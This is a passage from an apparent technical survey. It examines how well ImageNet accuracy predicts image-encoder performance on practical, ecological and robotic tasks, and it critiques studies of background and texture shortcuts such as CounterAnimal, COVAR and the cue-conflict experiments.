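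Rebuilt datasets offer a second kind of evidence. On ImageNetV2 the order of the models barely changed, but Recht and colleagues included models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, and a stable order is easier to achieve across such a wide range. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that differs much more from ImageNet. They picked 1,000 classes that don't occur in ImageNet and took 1,000 images for each from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images. They selected the images only by how similar the caption was to the definition of the class, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones, with the same tuning budget for each.

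The nine designs ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion on both. Their accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. This is good evidence that a decade of work on ImageNet produced designs that are better in general. It is less helpful for choosing between two current encoders, because neighbouring designs were on average 3.5 points apart on ImageNet and all nine were trained from scratch on the new dataset.

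Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on these studies to analyze what ImageNet scores can support. They argue that a score can be extended to other benchmarks only if it stays similar across related tasks and image sources. Absolute accuracies fail this condition. Models trained on ImageNet also do much worse on LAIONet, a re-creation of ImageNet from LAION images. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt, who built LAIONet, attribute the drop to ImageNet's unusually stereotypical pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that rankings do meet the condition, and that this is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. But the alternative datasets behind this conclusion contain only images from the web.

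### Six practical datasets

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) looked for datasets collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned each one's settings extensively. The second column of the table below gives rank correlations, and the next two give linear correlations among models above 70% on ImageNet. The last column shows how well the average score on the other five datasets predicts the ranking.

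| Task | ImageNet, all 19 models (rank) | ImageNet, 14 models above 70% | The same plus two newer models | Other five datasets, all 19 models (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Melanoma | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
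| Land use (EuroSAT) | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The correlations among the 14 better models are low but very uncertain. For camera traps, the correlation is 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.64, and adding two models, Swin and CAFormer, raised it to 0.43. The slopes are more informative. Among the original 14, models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about 3 points higher on proteins and 1 point higher on camera traps, but half a point or less on each of the other four tasks.

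A low slope can mean that a task is nearly solved, as with EuroSAT, where most models exceed 99%. Eye disease classification still had room for improvement, since the winners of a public competition scored 0.936 out of a possible 1. Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with a ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the larger ResNet-152. More varied image distortions during training raised the score by about 0.03, but a better ImageNet model didn't raise it. In the cassava competition, the winning team's EfficientNet-B4 scored 89.5%, and its MobileNet, a small network for phones, scored 89.4%.

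The two studies found very different results, although Kornblith worked on both. Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images explains the difference, having established that all 12 earlier datasets came from the web. The range of models doesn't explain it, because their 14 models cover 12 points of ImageNet accuracy and the earlier 16 networks covered only 9. The test procedure doesn't explain it either, because Fang and colleagues found a strong correlation when they applied theirs to CIFAR-10, one of the earlier datasets. Their six datasets are also generally further from ImageNet by Fréchet inception distance, but the two groups overlap. Aircraft photographs from the web are further from ImageNet (183) than camera-trap pictures are (163), so this distance can't be the whole explanation.

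How well ImageNet rankings predict performance also depends on the metric. On melanoma, they predict models' ranking by plain accuracy better than their ranking by area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks malignant images above benign ones. The area under the curve is the score that matters to a clinic, because only 8.8% of the images are malignant and a program that always answers "benign" is therefore 91% accurate.

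The last column of the table is the most useful for benchmark designers. For four of the six tasks, the average over the other five datasets predicted the ranking better than ImageNet did, and Fang and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant. The differences were largest for camera traps and eye disease. These tasks have little in common visually, so models seem to differ in some general quality that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

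Changing the pre-training data also improved performance. The best CLIP model, with an ImageNet accuracy of 85.4%, outperformed all 19 original models. On camera traps it scored 83.2%, several points above any of them.

### The benchmark lottery

New self-supervised methods often beat their predecessors by about one point on ImageNet. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains carry over even to variants of ImageNet. They fitted a linear probe to each of 12 self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet. The rank correlations in this table are derived from their published rankings.

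| Test | Rank correlation with ImageNet | Rank of DINO | Rank of SwAV | Rank of MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReaL | 0.97 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.92 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.77 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.62 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.60 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

MoCo is 0.7 points less accurate than DINO on ImageNet but 5.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 6.9 points more accurate on Sketch. The differences on ImageNet-R and Sketch are far too large to be due to the choice of test images. Among the seven encoders with the highest ImageNet accuracy (72.8% to 75.1%), the rank correlation between ImageNet and ImageNet-R accuracy is −0.36. Seven models are too few to show that the true relationship is negative, but ImageNet accuracy clearly did not help identify which of these seven was best on drawings.

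The ImageNet-A results deserve less weight because every encoder scored between 1.1% and 3.3%. At that level, a few dozen lucky guesses can move a model several places in the ranking.

Ozbulak and colleagues call benchmark choice a lottery because the model that appears best depends on which benchmark researchers happen to use. The problem is much greater for renditions and sketches than for new photographs. It also occurs among far stronger encoders. AM-RADIO and DINOv3 are nearly tied on ImageNet but more than ten points apart on ObjectNet.

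### BioBench

The variants still use ImageNet's classes. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts performance in ecology, where both the classes and the cameras are different. BioBench has nine tasks and 3.1 million images:

- species of fungi, plants, pressed herbarium specimens, plankton and animals in camera traps (five tasks),
- behaviour of mammals in drone footage and in web videos (two tasks),
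- traits of fish,
- identity of individual beluga whales.

Stevens froze 46 pretrained encoders from 11 families and fitted a simple classifier to their features for each task. The usual score is macro-F1. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Two tasks, fish traits and fungi, use the customary metrics of their fields instead.

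Across the 46 encoders, ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the BioBench average (R-squared 0.34, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.58). The rank correlation was 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.64) across all encoders and 0.42 (interval 0.15 to 0.65) among those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that web-photo leaderboards are no longer a trustworthy proxy for progress in scientific AI. On the project's website, *BioBench Leaderboard* (2025), Stevens and Gu go further and say that rankings above 75% "become noise".

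The figures don't support the stronger statement, because the interval around 0.42 excludes zero. The paper also gives the drop as 0.55 to 0.42 in one place and 0.82 to 0.55 in another. It reports that the correlation falls below 0.25 on three individual tasks, but the text and the accompanying figure name different tasks.

### Does ImageNet fail at the top?

The drop from 0.55 to 0.42 is weak evidence that ImageNet becomes less informative for strong models. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and a narrower range of accuracies would lower the correlation anyway. By the formula above, this effect would explain the whole drop if accuracies above 75% were spread about 70% as widely as those of all 46 encoders. The actual spread is probably much narrower. Stevens lists the top encoder of each family, and among these, accuracies above 75% are spread only about 15% as widely as all those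 listed.

| Top encoder of each family | ImageNet | BioBench average | BioBench tasks on which it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | mammals in web videos |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 | mammals in drone footage |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | fish traits, camera traps, plankton |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 36.9 | none |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | none |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | fungi, herbarium, plants |
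| BioCLIP | 58.5 | 34.3 | none |
| MegaDescriptor | 49.9 | 20.5 | none |
| V-JEPA | 49.0 | 22.9 | belugas |
| BioTrove | 45.3 | 31.4 | none |
| SAM 2 | 33.9 | 18.7 | none |

ImageNet accuracy predicts the BioBench average surprisingly well in this table, with a rank correlation of 0.92 and an R-squared of 0.81. The correlation must therefore be much weaker among the other 35 encoders. For the six encoders above 75%, the rank correlation is 0.72, though six models allow only a rough estimate. SigLIP 2 ranks first on both measures, so a user who picked it for its ImageNet accuracy would also have picked the encoder with the highest BioBench average.

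The main exception is BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on pictures of organisms. It ties with DINOv2 on BioBench although its ImageNet accuracy is 6.7 points lower. Specialised training data can evidently make up for much lower ImageNet accuracy.

The best model also depends on the task, which the average doesn't show. SigLIP 2 leads on only one of the nine. On fungi, it scores 39.0, compared with 51.0 for BioCLIP 2 and 41.6 for BioTrove, another model trained on organisms, even though BioTrove's ImageNet accuracy is only 45.3%. *LOVM* (2023) explains that ranking models by ImageNet score gives the same order for every dataset, while the true order varies between datasets.

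Two of the nine tasks add little information. On plankton, all the encoders score between 2.1 and 4.2, and random guessing would score 2.1. On belugas, the best score is 9.2, compared with 66.5 for a specialised system. A simple classifier on frozen features seems poorly suited to telling whales apart, so the encoders' ranking on that task may not hold once users fine-tune them.

### How often does ImageNet pick the wrong model?

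Stevens translates the rank correlations into a more tangible figure, the share of pairs in which the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy is worse on BioBench. The formula is

share misranked = (1 − correlation) / 2.

The formula is exact for Kendall's tau, which counts pairs, if there are no ties. But Stevens applies it to Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from differences in rank. For the five invented models in the first section, the Spearman correlation on task X is 0.6, so the formula gives 20%, but the benchmark puts three of the ten pairs, or 30%, in the wrong order.

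There is no exact conversion from Spearman's correlation to the share of misranked pairs. If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), then

τ = (2/π) arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)),

where ρ is Spearman's correlation.

| | Spearman | Misranked, according to Stevens | Misranked, converted through tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 encoders | 0.55 | 22% | 31% |
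| Above 75% on ImageNet | 0.42 | 29% (30% in the abstract) | 36% |

BioBench scores may not follow this distribution, so the converted figures are approximate. Results that include both statistics show a gap of similar size. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026), one method of predicting how 23 models would rank on five tasks had average Kendall and Spearman correlations of 0.352 and 0.465. The formula gives 32% with the Kendall correlation and 27% with the Spearman correlation.

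The mistake overstates how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on ecology tasks, so correcting it strengthens the case for BioBench. When two encoders both score above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher score does better on ecology about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Tasks other than ordinary classification

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers trained on plenty of labelled images. *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation of 13 self-supervised models on 40 tasks, in which ImageNet accuracy correlated well with recognition from many examples but poorly with few-shot learning, object detection and dense prediction (tasks that need an answer for every pixel). ImageNet accuracy is therefore a doubtful substitute for a few-shot benchmark such as FewTrans.

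ImageNet accuracy may predict performance in robot control even less well, but the evidence is limited. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) compares four encoders inside two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robot performance was 0.20 on both sets of tasks for the first model, and −0.40 and 0.20 for the second. Four encoders can be ranked in only 24 ways, so these values are compatible with almost any true relationship. SigLIP, the best encoder for the first model, appears to be the worst on ImageNet, but its accuracy is zero-shot while DINOv2's comes from a linear probe, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

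*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) compares encoders in four robotic settings. In a simulator with unrealistic graphics, CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly, and encoders trained on ImageNet did better. In all four settings, the robots' success correlated strongly with how accurately a model could recover the state of the simulated environment from an encoder's features. Measuring this accuracy is quicker than training a robot with every encoder, but it requires a simulator that records the true state.

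### When ImageNet accuracy is enough

ImageNet accuracy is still a reasonable way to shortlist general-purpose encoders. Large differences in accuracy usually carry over to other tasks, even in ecology, and an encoder 20 points behind the leaders is unlikely to be the best choice for ordinary photographs. ImageNet accuracy also works for comparing network designs trained on the same data with the same settings, which is close to what Kornblith et al. and Salaudeen and Hardt tested.

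The shortlist for a specialised subject should include encoders trained on that subject, whatever their ImageNet accuracy. A 75% cut-off would have excluded BioTrove, which beats SigLIP 2 on fungi.

ImageNet accuracy isn't enough to choose between encoders that score within a point or two of each other, partly because some of the labels are wrong. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues found several models whose predictions matched the corrected ReaL labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. High accuracy on ImageNet also doesn't imply a similar score on another task. DINOv2 scores 86.7% on ImageNet but 30.5 on BioBench's camera-trap images.

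Making the final choice between encoders requires labelled images from the task itself. With 500 test images and an accuracy around 70%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and somewhat less for the difference between two encoders tested on the same images. A test of this size can detect a gap like the one between SigLIP 2 and BioCLIP 2 on fungi. If the gap is too small to detect, the user can choose by cost or speed. Users with too few labels can look for published results on several tasks with similar images, since the other practical datasets in the study by Fang and colleagues were usually a better guide than ImageNet.

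## Testing whether models rely on backgrounds and textures

If a shortcut, such as recognising polar bears by the snow, works on every test image, accuracy on those images won't reveal it, even if they come from the user's own task. To detect it, researchers keep the object the same, change the cue and compare accuracy.

Waterbirds, an older test of this kind, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The model has to say whether each one is a water bird or a land bird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

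| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Land birds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

CLIP does worse whenever the bird and the background don't match, so the background must influence its answers. The difficulty of land scenes alone can't explain this, because CLIP would then do worse on them with both kinds of bird. But the pictures are artificial, and the problem might be smaller in real photographs.

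### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife sightings. The animals are all ImageNet classes.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damage, several species or mostly hidden animals.
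3. They labelled each background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

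The table shows some of the results. In names such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the size of the network (B, L, H, G and bigG, from small to large) and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels. DataComp and DFN are web datasets filtered more strictly than LAION.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
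| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

All 21 CLIP models in the study were 9 to 30 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. But the difference is inconsistent among models with the same accuracy on the easy photographs. On the hard photographs, the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet is 4.4 points ahead of its CLIP counterpart, ConvNeXt-L is 1.6 points ahead, and VGG-11 is slightly behind OpenAI's CLIP. The choice of photographs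 also puts CLIP at a disadvantage, much as the choice of images in ImageNet-A disadvantages models similar to ResNet-50.

Wang and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. But on the logit scale used for effective robustness, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.75, so most of the improvement is expected from a more accurate model. Filtering the training data seems to help more than adding to it. For ViT-L/14, the gap is 17.6 points with LAION-400M, 16.0 with the five times larger LAION-2B and 9.4 with DataComp-1B.

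They also give a theoretical reason why learning from captions doesn't prevent background reliance. In their simplified model, an image has one feature that depends on the object y and one that depends on the background a, where both y and a are either +1 or −1:

z_object ~ N(μ_o · y, σ_o²), z_background ~ N(μ_b · a, σ_b²).

In the training data, the background label a equals the object label y in a share p of the images. If p is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough, a linear version of CLIP provably makes many errors on images where a and y differ. Intuitively, the caption "a polar bear" appears with snow nearly as reliably as with the bear, so training rewards the model for matching either.

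In an experiment that supports this, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on images of objects with coloured backgrounds, where each class had its own colour in about 80% of the images. Fine-tuning with captions made the model no more robust than ordinary classifier training did, even when the captions named the colour.

CounterAnimal is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal features, uses its easy group for training and its hard group for testing. Attributing the performance gap between the groups to reliance on backgrounds, however, assumes that the groups differ only in their backgrounds.

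### Removing the background

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. They used a segmentation program to outline every object in a photograph. For each outline, they painted everything outside it grey, cropped the image to the object and ran CLIP on the result. They kept the outline that produced the highest probability for the correct class. A user couldn't do this without already knowing the correct class, but it helps diagnose the cause of the gap.

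For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have disappeared if backgrounds were the only cause. When the researchers chose the outline without using the correct answer, the gap fell to 8.8, so knowing the answer made little difference. The gap stayed above 5 points for every CLIP model they tested.

It hardly changed for some models, including ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, so backgrounds may explain little of these models' remaining losses on CounterAnimal.

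Removing the background eliminated 43% of the gap for the first model, but some of that improvement may have come from cropping, which also enlarges small animals. Rubinstein and colleagues also cite a smaller reduction, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, which takes the outline as an extra input. Its input still includes the background, so this result doesn't show the effect of removing it.

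The animals themselves probably differ between the groups. Flamingos are in the water in the easy group and in the sky in the hard one, so their pose differs as well as the background. With about 150 photographs per animal in each group, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 5 points, the same as the threshold for keeping an animal. Chance can't explain the large average gaps, but some animals may have met the threshold because their hard group happened to contain more photographs that are difficult for other models too.

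### Finding the regions behind a prediction

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify the cause of each error separately. Their method, CCI, works as follows:

1. A program groups the patches of an image into seven clusters with similar CLIP features, such as the animal, the water and the sky.
2. It hides one cluster from CLIP and measures how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls, Δs_k = s − s_k.
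3. It repeats this for every cluster and computes each one's share of the total, w_k = Δs_k / Σ_j Δs_j.
4. A segmentation program outlines the object. If the important regions overlap more with the background than with the object, the error counts as background-driven.
5. For the other errors, GPT-4o judges whether the two classes look alike, as jaguars and cheetahs do.

The regions CCI identifies affect CLIP's predictions. When Agarwal and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance, CLIP's accuracy fell faster with CCI's ranking than with the rankings from the other methods they tried.

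On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. They account for 1.4 percentage points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates, about a tenth. Confusion between similar classes made up 60% of all errors.

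A tenth is far less than the 43% from removing the background. The two figures come from different CLIP models, but CCI probably also underestimates the background's role. Suppose an animal's spots lead CLIP to score jaguar and cheetah almost equally, and the grass behind it raises the wrong label's score above the right one's. CCI would attribute the error to the animal, even though a different background would have changed the answer. Still, both methods suggest that backgrounds cause less than half of the gap.

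CounterAnimal also misses shortcuts that lead to correct answers. In one photograph, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but relied mainly on the water around the bird.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to place each object in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room. They then varied the size, viewpoint, orientation, position and crop of these 33,000 images, for a total of 396,000. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), 41 people rated how well the editor had preserved the objects and gave an average of 4.86 out of 5.

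Changing the background lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points. The drop was close to zero for chimpanzees and warplanes but over 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. An average across classes can therefore hide how heavily the model relies on the background for some of them.

CCI attributes only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background. Those errors occur on 7.5% of all the images, which is less than a third of the 23.8-point loss. The editor was supposed to change only the background, so either the editing itself makes images harder to recognise or CCI misses much of the background's influence. Redrawing each photograph with its original kind of background would help separate these explanations.

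The table shows eight of the 18 CLIP variants they tested, a group that includes SigLIP models.

| Model | Training data | New background: accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Smaller object: accuracy | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
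| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (SO/14) | WebLI | 63.3 | 25.3 | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| ViT-H/14, larger images | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

Larger models make fewer errors, but the share of errors driven by the background stays about the same. SigLIP 2 is one of the more accurate models, yet a quarter of its errors are background-driven. These errors occur on 9.3% of all images, compared with 7.5% for OpenAI's older and much less accurate ViT-B/16.

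Agarwal and colleagues recommend smaller patches and filtered training data, but the evidence for both is mixed. Smaller patches reduced the background-driven share for models trained on DataComp, but not for OpenAI's models on the new backgrounds. The model with the highest share on smaller objects was trained on filtered data.

Shrinking the object roughly doubles the background-driven share for most models. Some of this increase is an artefact of the measure, because almost any set of important regions will overlap mostly with the background when the object is tiny. But the background clearly causes some of the errors. In one image, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track at normal size but called it a freight car when it was shrunk.

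The supplement also lists the classes that CLIP predicted most often for each background. For railway tracks, they were locomotive, bullet train and freight car. COVAR contains no bullet trains or freight cars, so those predictions must have come from the tracks or from confusion with its electric locomotives. The prediction "bullfrog" for swamps is weaker evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds, because COVAR does contain bullfrogs.

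### Failures inside CLIP

CLIP can also go wrong because of the class name. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for both kinds of failure with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks CLIP's feature vector x into parts:

x = Σ_j a_j v_j + b + ε.

Each v_j is a fixed direction that often represents something recognisable, such as red tones or printed text, and a_j is the strength of that direction in the image. The constant b is the same for every image, and ε is the reconstruction error. The autoencoder has 30,000 components, but at most 64 are active for any one image.

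If y is the similarity between the image and a class name, the contribution of component j is approximately

R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j.

Dreyer and colleagues calculated the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of this contribution over genuine images of the class. They then looked at images of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the class name, and flagged components for which

z = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j

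exceeded 3. Finally, they checked the flagged cases by hand.

The search found 232 failure cases in CLIP ViT-B/16. Two thirds were problems with names, with 78 involving compound names such as "Egyptian cat" and 76 involving words with several meanings, such as "crane". Another 21 involved text in the image. Only 57 were spurious visual correlations, the kind of shortcut that CounterAnimal is meant to detect.

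Errors from ambiguous class names are easier to fix than errors from visual shortcuts. Fuller descriptions and prompt templates improved the separation of real class members from misleading images by 0.15 in area under the ROC curve for ambiguous words, but changed it by −0.005 for visual shortcuts, well within the margin of error.

Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real class members from the misleading images. How much better is uncertain, because Dreyer and colleagues found the failure cases by searching ViT-B/16, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

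They also found that linear probes were more vulnerable to visual shortcuts than classifiers built from class names. The test may have been especially hard for the probes, because they learned from ImageNet photographs and the test included 50 known ImageNet artefacts. But the result fits Singh and colleagues' finding that replacing CLIP's class-name vectors with a trained classifier reduced its robustness.

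Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect melanoma using features from a CLIP model for skin images, and found that it associated a red tint with harmless lesions. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Training the probe with random amounts of the red component added to the features reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 points to 5.1. They changed the colour of the whole image, including the lesion, so the test shows that the probe relied on redness, but not whether it relied on the background specifically.

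### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known claim about textures is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards them. Many researchers concluded this from a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The experiment used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. For example, one picture had the shape of an aeroplane and the texture of clocks. People mostly named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture.

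Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment is misleading. Their basic objection is that it measures which cue wins in a conflict, and not how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs. They also criticise the design:

- The "texture" often included colours and recognisable parts of objects.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to detect.
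- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories to 20 people and 12 networks. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names.

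They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping the main edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
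|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture within each piece unchanged, so a network that used only texture should still be accurate. But the basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy with the finer grid, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. EfficientNet, a newer design, did even worse, but CLIP came close to human performance on every measure.

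The treatments differ in strength, so the table doesn't show that local shape matters more than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and the researchers acknowledge that similar distortions in training may have prepared some networks for this.

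Comparing people and networks on the same treatment avoids the problem that treatments differ in strength. When images were smoothed, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5%, about ten times as much. Early networks therefore depended more on fine surface detail than people do, even if the paper's title suggests otherwise. With modern training, ResNet-50 lost 13.3%, and CLIP lost only 5.1%.

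### Medical and satellite images

Which cues are useful also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 15 datasets, five each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is accuracy on the original images.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs performed worst when shuffling disrupted local shape. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. Smoothing affected satellite images the most, probably because fields and residential areas are easier to recognise by their surface pattern than by their outline.

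Relying on texture or colour can be legitimate. The surface pattern of a field is part of what makes it a field, and colour can help to diagnose a skin disease. A cue is a shortcut only if it can change while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers need to know the subject to judge this, because a drop in accuracy looks the same whether or not the cue is a shortcut.

### Which shortcut claims survive

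Even without CounterAnimal, there is evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds. Rubinstein and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. With accurate outlines of the birds, CLIP ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, removed background information from CLIP's features instead of the pixels, and raised worst-group accuracy on a popular test by 22.6%.

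Much of each gap in CounterAnimal has causes other than reliance on backgrounds, so the gaps don't measure that reliance. They also don't establish that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do. For textures, the evidence supports the claim that early convolutional networks rely on them more than people do, but not the stronger claim that these networks ignore shape. The difference from people is much smaller for several newer models.

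These findings are consistent with the gains on the ImageNet variants, because a model can use both the bear and the snow. As it gets better at recognising bears, its accuracy rises on almost every test, but its predictions in difficult cases can still depend on the snow. These studies cover only cues that people can see, not camera or compression traces, and most of their models are older than DINOv3.

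Users who suspect that a model relies on a particular background can test this by copying the design of Waterbirds with real photographs. They need two classes and two backgrounds, with enough images of all four combinations. If the model does worse on each class against the other class's usual background, it is probably using the background. Comparing a single class on two backgrounds, as CounterAnimal does, can't rule out that one set of photographs is harder for some other reason.

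## Testing for shortcuts that the benchmark shares with the training data

If a shortcut works as well on the test images as it did in training, relying on it raises the score.

Suppose 95% of the images in both the training and test sets show an object with its usual cue, and 5% show it without. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, used these proportions for each of two cues in the training set of UrbanCars, a collection of composite pictures of cars. If the test set has the same mix,

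total accuracy = 0.95 × accuracy on typical images + 0.05 × accuracy on atypical images.

The table applies this to three invented models.

| | Typical images | Atypical images | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 60 | 88.5 | 30 |
| New model | 95 | 60 | 93.25 | 35 |
| Model that fails on all atypical images | 95 | 0 | 90.25 | 95 |

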